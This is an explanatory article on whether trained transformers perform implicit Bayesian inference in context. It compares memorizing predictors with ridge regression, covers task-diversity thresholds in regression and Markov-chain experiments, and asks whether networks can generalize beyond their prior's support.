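# Which prior a trained transformer is Bayesian with respect to

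## What does it mean to say that a trained transformer is Bayesian?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible next item. Large language models are transformers, and researchers also train much smaller transformers on coin flips or regression problems to study them. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on the training sequences. The weights don't change after training, but a trained transformer can still get better at a task within a single prompt because the prompt contains examples of the task. Researchers call this in-context learning.

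*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates in-context learning with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The prompt consisted of statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt included no instruction to give nationalities.

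A short biography tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so predicting its next word well depends on recognising that the document is a biography. Xie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that each training document begins with a random draw of a hidden "concept", which then governs the words. A prompt that lists names and nationalities is evidence about the concept, and the best forecast averages over the concepts that remain plausible. The prompt also differs from the training documents, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the most probable answer still converges to the right one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. Their result depends on the assumption that the language model reproduces its training distribution exactly, which they did not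 try to show.

### A coin under two priors

The general account replaces "concept" with latent task: the unobserved thing that generated one sequence, such as the bias of a coin. A prior is a probability distribution over latent tasks, held before any of the prompt comes in. The likelihood is the rule that gives the probability of the data for a given latent task. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one, which yields the posterior, a revised distribution over latent tasks. The forecast for the next item, the posterior predictive, averages over latent tasks with the posterior as weights. For a latent task $\tau$ and a prompt $x_{1:n}$,

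$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid \tau, x_{1:n})\,p(\tau\mid x_{1:n})\,d\tau,\qquad p(\tau\mid x_{1:n})\propto p(x_{1:n}\mid\tau)\,p(\tau).$$

A coin with an unknown probability of heads can be given different priors. One puts half its weight on a probability of 0.2 and half on 0.8. Another spreads its weight uniformly from 0 to 1. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses both priors. Under the two-point prior, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After three heads in three flips, the odds are 64 to 1, and the predicted probability of another head is (64 × 0.8 + 0.2)/65, or about 0.791. Under the uniform prior, the predicted probability after $h$ heads in $n$ flips is given by Laplace's formula, $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is 4/5 after the same three heads.

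| Prompt | Forecast of heads, two-point prior | Forecast of heads, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Three heads | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| Ten heads | 0.800 | 0.917 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 0.798 | 0.667 |
| Five heads, five tails | 0.500 | 0.500 |

After three heads, the forecasts from the two priors differ by less than 0.01, so an experimenter who tested a network only on that prompt would need to detect a difference that small to tell which prior it follows. The difference is much larger after ten heads, because the two-point prior allows no bias above 0.8 and its forecast levels off there, while the forecast from the uniform prior keeps rising towards 1. A prompt with as many heads as tails can't distinguish the two, however long it is, because every prior symmetric about one half gives a forecast of 0.5. A match between a network and a Bayesian predictor is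 therefore evidence for a particular prior only if other plausible priors give different forecasts on the prompts tested.

### Why low training loss favours the posterior predictive

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a transformer. The reason to expect Bayesian forecasts lies in the training data and the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Suppose that for every training sequence a computer draws a fresh latent task from the prior and then generates the items from that task. Language models and most of the small sequence models train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the item that actually came next. Fix a prompt $c$, write $p(y\mid c)$ for the frequency with which $y$ follows $c$ in the training distribution, and write $q(y\mid c)$ for the network's forecast. The expected loss on that prompt is

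$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The expected loss is therefore lowest when $q=p$. This $p(y\mid c)$ is the posterior predictive under the training distribution, because among all the training sequences that begin with $c$, the latent tasks occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. For example, if coins are drawn from the two-point prior, 64 in 65 of those that come up heads three times running have bias 0.8. A network can therefore give the Bayesian answer just by matching the frequencies in its training data.

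Regression experiments usually train on squared error, where the network outputs one number $m$ in place of a distribution. The expected loss then splits in a similar way:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^2\mid c\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid c)+\big(m-\mathbb{E}[y\mid c]\big)^2.$$

For a network trained with squared error, the best output is the posterior mean, the average of $y$ under the posterior predictive. This output doesn't depend on any other feature of the distribution, so two priors that imply the same posterior means describe the network equally well.

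The argument predates its application to language models. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) described training on sampled tasks as implicitly filtering the samples by Bayes' rule. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues turned this into a method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They chose a prior, drew artificial datasets from it, hid some of the labels in each, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest. Given a new dataset, the trained network produced an approximate posterior predictive in a single pass. They checked it against Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth functions for which the exact answer is computable, and the means and confidence intervals were nearly identical. On priors with no exact formula, the network was more than 200 times faster than the standard approximations. In this line of work, researchers choose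 the prior as an engineering decision and treat a mismatch with it as an approximation error.

Calling a trained transformer Bayesian is a claim about how its outputs depend on its inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the usual term for this, "amortized" inference, in which the work of inference is done once, during training. Afterwards the network approximates the mapping from prompts to forecasts that Bayes' rule would define, without applying the rule to an explicit prior. A transformer could be Bayesian in this sense even if nothing inside it looked like a prior or a posterior.

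### The ideal minimiser and the actual network

The derivation describes the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss, which a finite network need not match after a finite amount of training. For the result to apply to a trained network, Genewein and colleagues require that the network be expressive enough to represent the posterior predictive and that training fully converge. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on the same two coin priors and found that both closely followed the corresponding Bayesian forecasts, but they point out that the earlier theory doesn't guarantee this.

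A transformer can have a nearly perfect training loss and still forecast badly on rare prompts, because the expected loss weights the error on each prompt by how often that prompt occurs. Under the two-point prior, a run of a hundred heads has a probability of about one in ten billion. The Bayesian forecast after such a run is still 0.8, but forecasting 0.95 instead would barely increase the expected training loss. For prompts that never occur in training, the posterior is undefined because its formula divides by zero. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) observed the problem with rare prompts when they trained a transformer on step functions and tested it on data that were less and less probable under that prior. Its predictions were close to the exact posterior on probable datasets, but drifted towards copying the value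 of the nearest data point on improbable ones. The architecture can also cause failures. A transformer of the type they used has no information about position and cannot count repeated inputs, so no amount of training will make it match a posterior that depends on that count.

The best current formal statement comes from Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They consider regression prompts of up to $p$ examples and split the expected squared error of any predictor $M$ in two:

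$$R(M)=\underbrace{R_{\mathrm{BG}}(M)}_{\text{Bayes Gap}}+\underbrace{R_{\mathrm{PV}}}_{\text{Posterior Variance}}.$$

The Bayes Gap is the average squared distance between the network's output and the posterior mean. The Posterior Variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples in the prompt, which no network can reduce. The two add up to the network's expected squared error. This follows from averaging the squared-error formula above over prompts, and it holds for every architecture.

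Their main theorem bounds the first term. For a network that computes $m$ features from each example and trains on $N$ prompts, the expected Bayes Gap is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of one example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast varies with the data. More features make the network more expressive, and more training data pin the features down. The proof covers only "uniform-attention" transformers, which give every example in the prompt equal weight. In standard transformers the weights depend on the prompt, and Wakayama and Suzuki name this as the main obstacle to extending the bound. Their experiments with a GPT-2 architecture, a standard one, showed the gap generally shrinking as either $N$ or $p$ grew.

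The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. Its bound applies to the network in a given class that fits the training data best, and it does not show whether gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, finds that network. The theorem also takes the prior as given. The Bayes Gap is a distance to the posterior mean under whatever distribution generated the training prompts, so the theorem is informative about a network's prior only to the extent that the gap is small.

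### Which prior?

In the coin example, every sequence had a fresh bias, so it was obvious what "the training distribution" was. Suppose instead that an experimenter draws fifty biases uniformly from 0 to 1 and generates all the training sequences from those fifty coins. There are now two candidate priors. The training-task prior puts a weight of one fiftieth on each of the fifty biases and zero everywhere else. The source prior is the uniform distribution they were drawn from. Researchers call the number of training tasks, $M$ (here fifty), the task diversity. The Bayesian predictor that uses the training-task prior is the memorizing predictor, and the one that uses the source prior is the generalizing predictor.

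The loss-minimiser argument implies that a network that minimised the loss exactly would match the memorizing predictor. All the training data come from the fifty listed coins, so that predictor has the lowest expected training loss. The generalizing predictor does slightly worse on those coins but better, on average, on a new coin from the same source.

Trained transformers do not always follow the prior over their training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on finitely many regression tasks. With enough tasks, the transformers' predictions came close to those of the continuous Gaussian prior from which those tasks were drawn. "Non-Bayesian" in the title means that this behaviour departs from the training-task prior. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically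 efficient inference?* (2026) cites the same experiments as an indication that task diversity "decides which prior the network follows". On that reading, the network remains Bayesian and only its prior changes.

If we can revise the prior, we can consider more than two candidates. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, note that a trained transformer only approximates the ideal posterior predictive, and they ask which prior it has internalized. A prior inferred from the model's behaviour is a fitted prior, meaning that someone chooses it after seeing that behaviour because it reproduces it.

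It is easy to fit a prior to a network's forecasts about a coin. Suppose the network gives a forecast of 0.85 after three heads, which matches neither prior in the table. A prior with about 68% of its weight on a bias of 0.88 and 32% on a fair coin produces that forecast. It also implies a forecast of 0.88 after ten heads and 0.76 before any flips. If the network's forecast on an empty prompt turned out to be 0.5, this prior would be wrong, but a defender of the Bayesian account could look for another that fitted all the forecasts so far. If a defender can answer every mismatch this way, it is unclear what observation could show the account to be false.

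Psychologists have had this dispute about models of human cognition. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) objected that theorists could alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that their models had become unfalsifiable. If the data had been different, they argued, a different Bayesian theory would have appeared to justify the same conclusion. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that a specific Bayesian model, with its assumptions declared, makes predictions that can fail. The Bayesian framework is a set of tools for building such models, and like other scientific frameworks it is kept or abandoned depending on whether the models prove useful. They added that calling behaviour optimal means nothing until someone has specified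 the problem and the assumptions.

The reply also applies to transformers, but it defends fewer claims than it seems to. "This network is Bayesian with respect to its training-task prior" is a model in their sense, and experiments can refute it. "This network is Bayesian with respect to some prior" also sounds like a factual claim, but it may only restate the framework. An experimenter who generates the data has an advantage over the psychologists, because the flips are known to be independent given the bias. That fixes the likelihood and leaves only the prior in dispute. The claim that the network is Bayesian with respect to some prior over coin biases then rules out any set of forecasts that no such prior could produce, and how much that excludes is partly a mathematical question.

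## What prior does a model use after training on finitely many regression tasks?

The case for revising a network's prior rests largely on one experiment with linear regression. Raventós and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on a limited list of tasks can solve tasks outside the list. Regression suits the question because the Bayes-optimal prediction has an exact formula under both the training-task prior and the source prior, so they could compare the network's outputs with both predictions.

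A latent task in this experiment is a vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input $x$, also eight numbers, with a target $y=w^\top x+\varepsilon$. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. A prompt contains up to 16 examples generated from the same $w$, and the network predicts each target from its input and the examples before it. Before training, the experimenters drew $M$ task vectors from a standard Gaussian in eight dimensions and kept that list fixed. Each training sequence used a random task from the list with new inputs and noise, so no sequence occurred twice and only the number of tasks was limited.

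The main network had the GPT-2 architecture with eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. That is two million sequences per task when the list has 64 tasks, and about 3,900 when it has 32,768. The longest list had $2^{20}$ tasks, about a million.

### The two formulas

The network trained on squared error, so its ideal output is the posterior mean of $y$. Since $y$ is linear in $w$, this equals the posterior mean of $w$ multiplied by the new input, and each Bayesian predictor comes down to an estimate of $w$. Under the training-task prior, the estimate after $n$ examples is

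$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)}.$$

The memorizing predictor takes a weighted average of the training tasks, and each task's weight shrinks exponentially with its squared error on the prompt. With enough examples in the prompt, nearly all the weight goes to the training task that fits best, even if it fits badly.

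Under the Gaussian source prior, the posterior density of $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\Big),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt and $y$ collects their targets. The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is itself Gaussian and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

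Statisticians know this as ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It contains no trace of the list.

The memorizing predictor and ridge regression give different estimates in a one-dimensional case with two training tasks, $w=+1$ and $w=-1$. The noise variance is still 0.25, and the prompt contains a single example with $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. The task $+1$ predicts $y$ with an error of 0.5, and the task $-1$ with an error of 1.5. Their weights are proportional to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$, so the odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of $+1$. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates $w$ at 0.96, while ridge regression gives $0.5/(1+0.25)=0.40$.

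After 16 such examples, the memorizing estimate is 1.00 and the ridge estimate is $8/16.25$, or 0.49. If the examples came from a task with $w=0.5$, only the ridge estimate is close, and the extra examples have only increased the posterior probability that the memorizing predictor assigns to a wrong value. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss because it is more accurate on listed tasks. After one example with $x=1$ and $y=1$ from a listed task, it estimates 0.999, while ridge regression gives 0.80.

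The comparison is informative only when the two predictors disagree. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, point out that for any fixed prompt the memorizing estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ grows, because a long enough list of Gaussian draws approximates the Gaussian. A network that matched ridge regression only when $M$ was that large would still be following its training-task prior. The experiment must therefore use task lists for which the network already behaves like ridge regression but the memorizing predictor does not.

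### From memorizing to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues found such lists. They measured each network's error on the training tasks, with fresh inputs and noise, and on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian. With up to about $2^6$ tasks, the network did as well as the memorizing predictor on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With longer lists, its errors on both kinds of task moved away from the memorizing predictor's and towards ridge regression's. Its error was then lower than the memorizing predictor's on new tasks but higher on the training tasks, so training had not reached the lower loss that the memorizing predictor achieves.

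They also tested tasks that lay between training tasks, by moving gradually from one training task's vector to another's. They rescaled each intermediate vector to the average length of the two ends, because averaging two vectors tends to give a shorter one. The memorizing predictor is accurate at the ends and poor in the middle, and a network trained on 32 tasks had the same pattern of errors. A network trained on 1,024 tasks did better in the middle than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression. One trained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge regression there too.

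These changes are gradual in $M$, so they don't by themselves locate a threshold. To find one, the experimenters varied the amount of training, raising the number of sequences in each training step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. On shorter lists, the extra data moved the network's outputs towards the memorizing predictor, as one would expect for a list of any length, since more sequences per task give the network more opportunity to learn the list. Beyond a point between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, the extra data instead moved the outputs closer to ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The reversal occurred at the same place when they doubled the number of training steps. They call this reversal the task-diversity threshold.

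They inferred that with unlimited sequences per task, the smooth crossover would sharpen into a phase transition between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. This is an extrapolation, because the main network's training data grew only fourfold.

Another possible explanation is that networks above the threshold had not trained for long enough. To check, they trained a smaller, four-layer network for two million steps, four times the usual number. This network has a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and the longer training did not change it. When the number of tasks, $M$, was small, the distance to ridge regression first fell and then rose, and the step at which it was smallest grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$. Beyond $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance was still falling at the last step, well after the step at which the trend predicted it would start to rise. They acknowledge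 that the training was still finite and that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, decayed over the run. This decay limits how much the network can change late in training.

The experimenters also averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of a network trained on unlimited Gaussian tasks, then measured the loss of the averaged network. Averaging barely raised the loss for lists of about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, but raised it a great deal for shorter lists. A network trained on a long list therefore resembles one trained on unlimited tasks in both its weights and its outputs.

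### What moves the threshold

The threshold rises roughly in proportion to the dimension of the task vectors, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. This is slow compared with the number of points needed to cover a space, which grows exponentially with its dimension. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the network stayed about equally close to ridge regression at every dimension Raventós and colleagues tried, while the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension increased. The network's resemblance to ridge regression therefore can't come from the training tasks being dense enough to imitate the Gaussian.

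*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) studies a simplified transformer and finds a similar dependence on dimension, but with a much smaller constant. With few training tasks, the transformer resembles the memorizing predictor on new tasks. Its shortfall on them drops sharply once the number of training tasks is about equal to the dimension. For eight dimensions that would be about eight tasks, compared with more than 16,000 for the eight-layer network. A plausible reason is that linear attention is poorly suited to computing the exponential weights in the memorizing formula, so the simplified network gains less from memorizing the training tasks.

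In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, adding layers to the small network or widening its internal vectors also raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no visible effect. If the threshold were only a limit on storage, extra width should have helped the main network memorize too, unless the limit lay elsewhere in the network. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, consistently lowered the threshold but made the network a worse approximation to ridge regression, so it did not simply improve generalization.

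### A blurred list and a different source

A prior between the training-task prior and the source prior is also plausible, because a network might be unable to store thousands of vectors precisely and might store them only approximately. This prior replaces the point mass at each of the $M$ training tasks with a Gaussian of variance $\epsilon^2$ centred on that task. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, it becomes the training-task prior.

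Blurring helps with new tasks. In the two-task example, blobs of variance 0.25 around $+1$ and $-1$ give an estimate of 0.63 after one example with $y=0.5$, and of 0.53 after sixteen. The estimate is initially pulled towards the nearest listed task, but more data can outweigh that pull.

Raventós and colleagues derived the formula for this predictor and searched by simulation for the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. Even at that width, the predictor had higher error than networks trained on $2^{13}$ or more tasks. This result rules out the whole family of equal round blobs, which had been proposed to rescue the Bayesian account, because no other width would have done better.

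The paper reports the network's advantage only for lists of $2^{13}$ tasks or more, so a blurred list is still a candidate for shorter ones. The blobs are also centred exactly on the training tasks, which makes the whole prior wider than the Gaussian source, with a variance of about $1+\epsilon^2$ in each direction instead of 1. Moving the centres towards zero would correct this, but the test doesn't include that version.

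The other control changed the source distribution of the tasks. If transformers had a built-in bias towards Gaussian priors, they would learn ridge regression whatever the source. The experimenters drew each coordinate of the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is not optimal for this source. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above it, more training reduced the error on new Laplace tasks, and the experimenters concluded that the network learns the optimal predictor for both the Gaussian and the Laplace source.

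Their baseline weakens that conclusion a little. They approximated the optimal Laplace predictor with a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. If the architecture imposed a Gaussian prior on every network, it would impose one on the baseline too, and the two networks would still agree. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) largely addresses this problem by training transformers on several other kinds of regression vector, including vectors with mostly zero entries and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. For each kind, the transformers' errors matched those of the Bayesian predictor, or of a strong substitute where the exact predictor was intractable. Transformers can evidently learn different priors from different training tasks, so a fixed Gaussian prior is an unlikely explanation of the regression results.

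The thousands of eight-dimensional vectors in the list are enough to estimate the mean and spread of the source distribution quite accurately, and ridge regression depends on nothing else about that distribution. A network could therefore learn the Gaussian's mean and spread long before it learned the individual tasks. This helps explain how the network could learn the source prior, but not why training should stop there when a lower loss is possible.

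### In what sense the result is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain how transformers learn new tasks in context. They suggested that training has some implicit regularization, a tendency towards certain solutions that is not specified by the loss, and that this lets the network learn tasks outside the training set. Their conclusion, like the word "non-Bayesian" in their title, applies only to the training-task prior.

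Carroll and colleagues describe the same result as possible "non-Bayesian pre-training". They reason that, under a Bayesian treatment of the network's weights, more data must eventually favour the weights with the lowest loss, however complicated the resulting predictor. By that standard, every network trained on a finite list of tasks should end up memorizing them. A network that keeps using ridge regression has departed from Bayesian behaviour during training, though its predictions within a prompt can still be Bayesian.

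Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reject the label altogether in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They think the only sensible question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and that assuming a preference for simple predictors during training can make ridge regression the rational choice. All three groups accept that ridge regression describes some of these networks at some stage of training. Their substantive disagreement is over whether those networks would still match ridge regression if training continued.

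### Whether the threshold is permanent

Some networks match ridge regression during training and then drift away from it. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* repeated the regression experiment with lists of 2 to $2^{20}$ tasks and tracked the error on new tasks throughout training. Networks with up to $2^6$ tasks ended at the memorizing predictor, and those with $2^{12}$ or more ended at ridge regression. Networks with $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ tasks matched ridge regression at first but ended somewhere between the two predictors.

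Carroll and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer network with 2.65 million parameters. When it was trained on 16 to 128 tasks, its error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. The network memorized lists of up to 128 tasks and converged to ridge regression with 362 or more. With 182 and 256 tasks, it ended between the two.

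They also found this detour without choosing the reference predictors in advance. They recorded the outputs of all their networks on the same 512 sequences at many points in training, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The second of these directions lined up with the difference between memorizing and ridge regression. The contrast between the two predictors is therefore a real feature of how the networks develop, whether or not experimenters look for it. However, the first two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave much of the networks' behaviour unexplained.

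A network trained on 128 tasks can match ridge regression for a time and then drift away from it, so one trained on 32,768 might do the same much later. Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why the drift seems to stop above the threshold, but reached no firm conclusion. One is that a network can store only so many tasks, but the limit here would have to be about 256 tasks, or 2,048 numbers, in a network with over a thousand times as many parameters. They didn't rule this out, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. Another is that training ended too soon. Networks trained on more tasks took longer to reach their best performance on new tasks, but those near the threshold still reached it well before training ended. A third is that networks become harder to change late in training. The networks' estimated complexity dropped at roughly the stage when a network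 near the threshold would have had to start drifting, and earlier work on a similar network had linked such a drop to a collapse of many internal weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues challenge the threshold directly, in an appendix that calls itself a refutation. Its target is the claim that above the threshold, further training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. They trained transformers for 100,000 steps on eight-dimensional regression with prompts of 32 examples. On lists of 256 and 512 tasks, generalization lasted for the whole run. For each stage of training they computed a relative distance,

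$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(\text{network},\text{ridge})-d(\text{network},\text{memorizing})}{d(\text{ridge},\text{memorizing})}\right),$$

which is 0 for a network identical to ridge regression and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. It kept rising. The network's outputs were moving closer to both predictors, and the distance to the memorizing predictor was shrinking faster.

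A network can approach ridge regression and memorize more at the same time. Suppose the outputs of ridge regression and the memorizing predictor are a distance of 1 apart, and the network's outputs are a blend of the two plus an error orthogonal to the difference between them. Early in training, the memorizing predictor makes up 10% of the blend and the error has size 0.3. Later, it makes up 20% and the error has shrunk to 0.1. The distance to ridge regression has fallen from 0.32 to 0.22 and the distance to the memorizing predictor from 0.95 to 0.81, while $d_{\text{rel}}$ has risen from 0.18 to 0.21. An experimenter who measured only the distance to ridge regression would see the network getting closer to it and miss that the share of memorization had doubled.

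This is a serious objection to how Raventós and colleagues identified their threshold. They placed it at the point where more training starts to reduce the network's distance to ridge regression. A shrinking general error can reduce that distance even while memorization grows, so their observation, though still valid, doesn't establish that networks above the threshold have stopped learning the list of training tasks.

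The appendix's evidence about where those networks end up is much less decisive. Its lists of 256 and 512 tasks are far shorter than $2^{14}$. Thresholds differ too much between networks for a direct comparison, but the small network of Raventós and colleagues also moved away from ridge regression on lists of that length, so a late move at 512 tasks would not contradict their results. Wurgaft and colleagues think it likely that every network they examined would eventually move away from ridge regression, though perhaps only after very long training. They are extrapolating from the rising curves, and some of their curves level off before reaching the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes removed the plateau, but in regression this worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps and failed when it rose over the first 5,000.

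Their theory of training also allows a network to generalize permanently. It predicts that the time before a network starts memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. They note that this time can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. The theory therefore allows a threshold in practice, but the threshold arises because memorizing so many tasks has little benefit, not because what the network can learn changes.

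### Two thresholds in Markov chains

The most detailed evidence on permanence comes from Markov chains rather than regression. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on these chains, which are random sequences where the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each latent task is a table of transition probabilities between ten states, and training used a fixed list of $K$ tables. A network that memorizes identifies the table behind the prompt and predicts from its stored copy. If it generalizes, it instead counts how often each state has followed the current one in the prompt, which also works for tables that were not in training.

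Gibson and colleagues found evidence for two thresholds. At the lower one, about 94 chains, networks switched from memorizing directly to generalizing first. They attribute this threshold to competition between two circuits inside the network. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training gains influence over the output, and the training signal to the other weakens. To test this explanation, they changed how quickly the circuits developed. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. A limit on storage would not predict the doubling, because slowing one circuit's learning does not change the network's capacity.

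The upper threshold is the number of chains above which, they propose, generalization is permanent rather than temporary. A network's training loss can fall below the generalizing predictor's only if the network has memorized something, so they measured the time from when each network began to generalize to when its loss fell that low. With $K$ chains, this delay grew approximately as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, which becomes infinite at 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains that networks had memorized, put the threshold at about 5,000. The threshold appears to depend on the network's capacity. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that converts a summary of the prompt into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

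The upper threshold is also an extrapolation, because training runs are finite and the training loss was still falling slowly on long lists. It has more support than the earlier ones, because two measurements give similar values and the simplified model suggests a mechanism. It is still unknown whether the same limit exists in regression. Carroll and colleagues' doubts about capacity apply there, since their network seemed far too large to run out of capacity at a few hundred tasks. The threshold they observed might correspond to the lower one in Markov chains, in which case the network would memorize the tasks with longer training, but their longest runs don't settle this.

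The phase a network is in therefore depends on the amount of training as well as the length of the task list. At any given amount of training, networks trained on short lists memorize them, and networks trained on long lists are close to ridge regression. With more training, the boundary can move towards longer lists. If it stops at a capacity limit, both phases last, because networks in the generalizing phase cannot store their lists. If it never stops, every network with a finite list would eventually stop approximating ridge regression. In both cases, a transformer's prior depends on its size and how long it has trained, and the same network may have a different prior a hundred thousand steps later.

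This dependence does not seem to be an artefact of comparing predictions. Aswadi and colleagues, who consider such comparisons fragile, also found the threshold and the temporary generalization when they recovered the prior by sampling from the network. The networks that match neither reference predictor are harder to interpret, because comparing them with two priors can't show whether some other prior would fit.

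## Do models ever act on a prior that played no part in making their data?

The networks trained by Raventós and colleagues followed a Gaussian prior that had at least produced their training tasks. It would be harder to call a network Bayesian if it also solved tasks that had zero probability under the source prior. Under Bayes' rule, a task that starts with zero probability keeps it however well the task fits the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) likewise point out in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a language model's posterior cannot select a task that had zero probability in pretraining.

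Doing well on an unusual mix of tasks is a weaker achievement that a Bayesian predictor can manage. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved that a pretrained transformer can predict at the optimal rate for every test distribution within a certain chi-squared distance of its training distribution. That distance is infinite when the test tasks have zero probability in training, so the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the prior's support, the set of tasks to which it gives weight.

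### Function families absent from training

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* contains some of the closest matches between a transformer and the prior built into its data. In one experiment, the first coordinate of each ten-dimensional task vector was +3 or −3, and the other nine were standard Gaussian. To find out which vector a network was using, the experimenters gave it 20 test inputs after the same prompt and solved for the weights its answers implied.

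When +3 and −3 were equally common in training, the implied first coordinate was about 0 on an empty prompt and moved to +3 or −3 as examples accumulated. When +3 was twice as common as −3, it started at 1, which is the prior mean (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 3). When every input in a prompt had a first coordinate of zero, the examples carried no information about the regression vector's first coordinate, and the implied value stayed where it started, as the posterior mean does. The agreement described above for other kinds of regression vector also held for low-rank regression, Fourier series and wavelets.

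The experimenters then tested the network on function families it had not trained on. Each function was a weighted sum of ten products, such as $x_1x_3$ or $x_2^2$. Ten variables give 55 such products, which make about 29 billion possible sets of ten. The network trained on functions from $K$ of these sets. With $K=10$, it did badly on other sets. As $K$ rose towards 5,000, its errors on new sets approached those of a network trained on the full collection and those of the lasso, a regression method that searches all 55 products for a few useful ones. Its accuracy on the training sets fell until its errors on training and new sets were almost identical. In a similar experiment with Fourier series, 100 of the 1,140 possible sets of frequencies were enough.

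*Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) presents this as a departure from the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution, and as surprising because so few families are needed. However, the experimenters had picked the training sets from the full collection, so a prior over that collection is a source prior, meaning it played a part in making the data. The result extends the regression finding from task vectors to whole families of functions.

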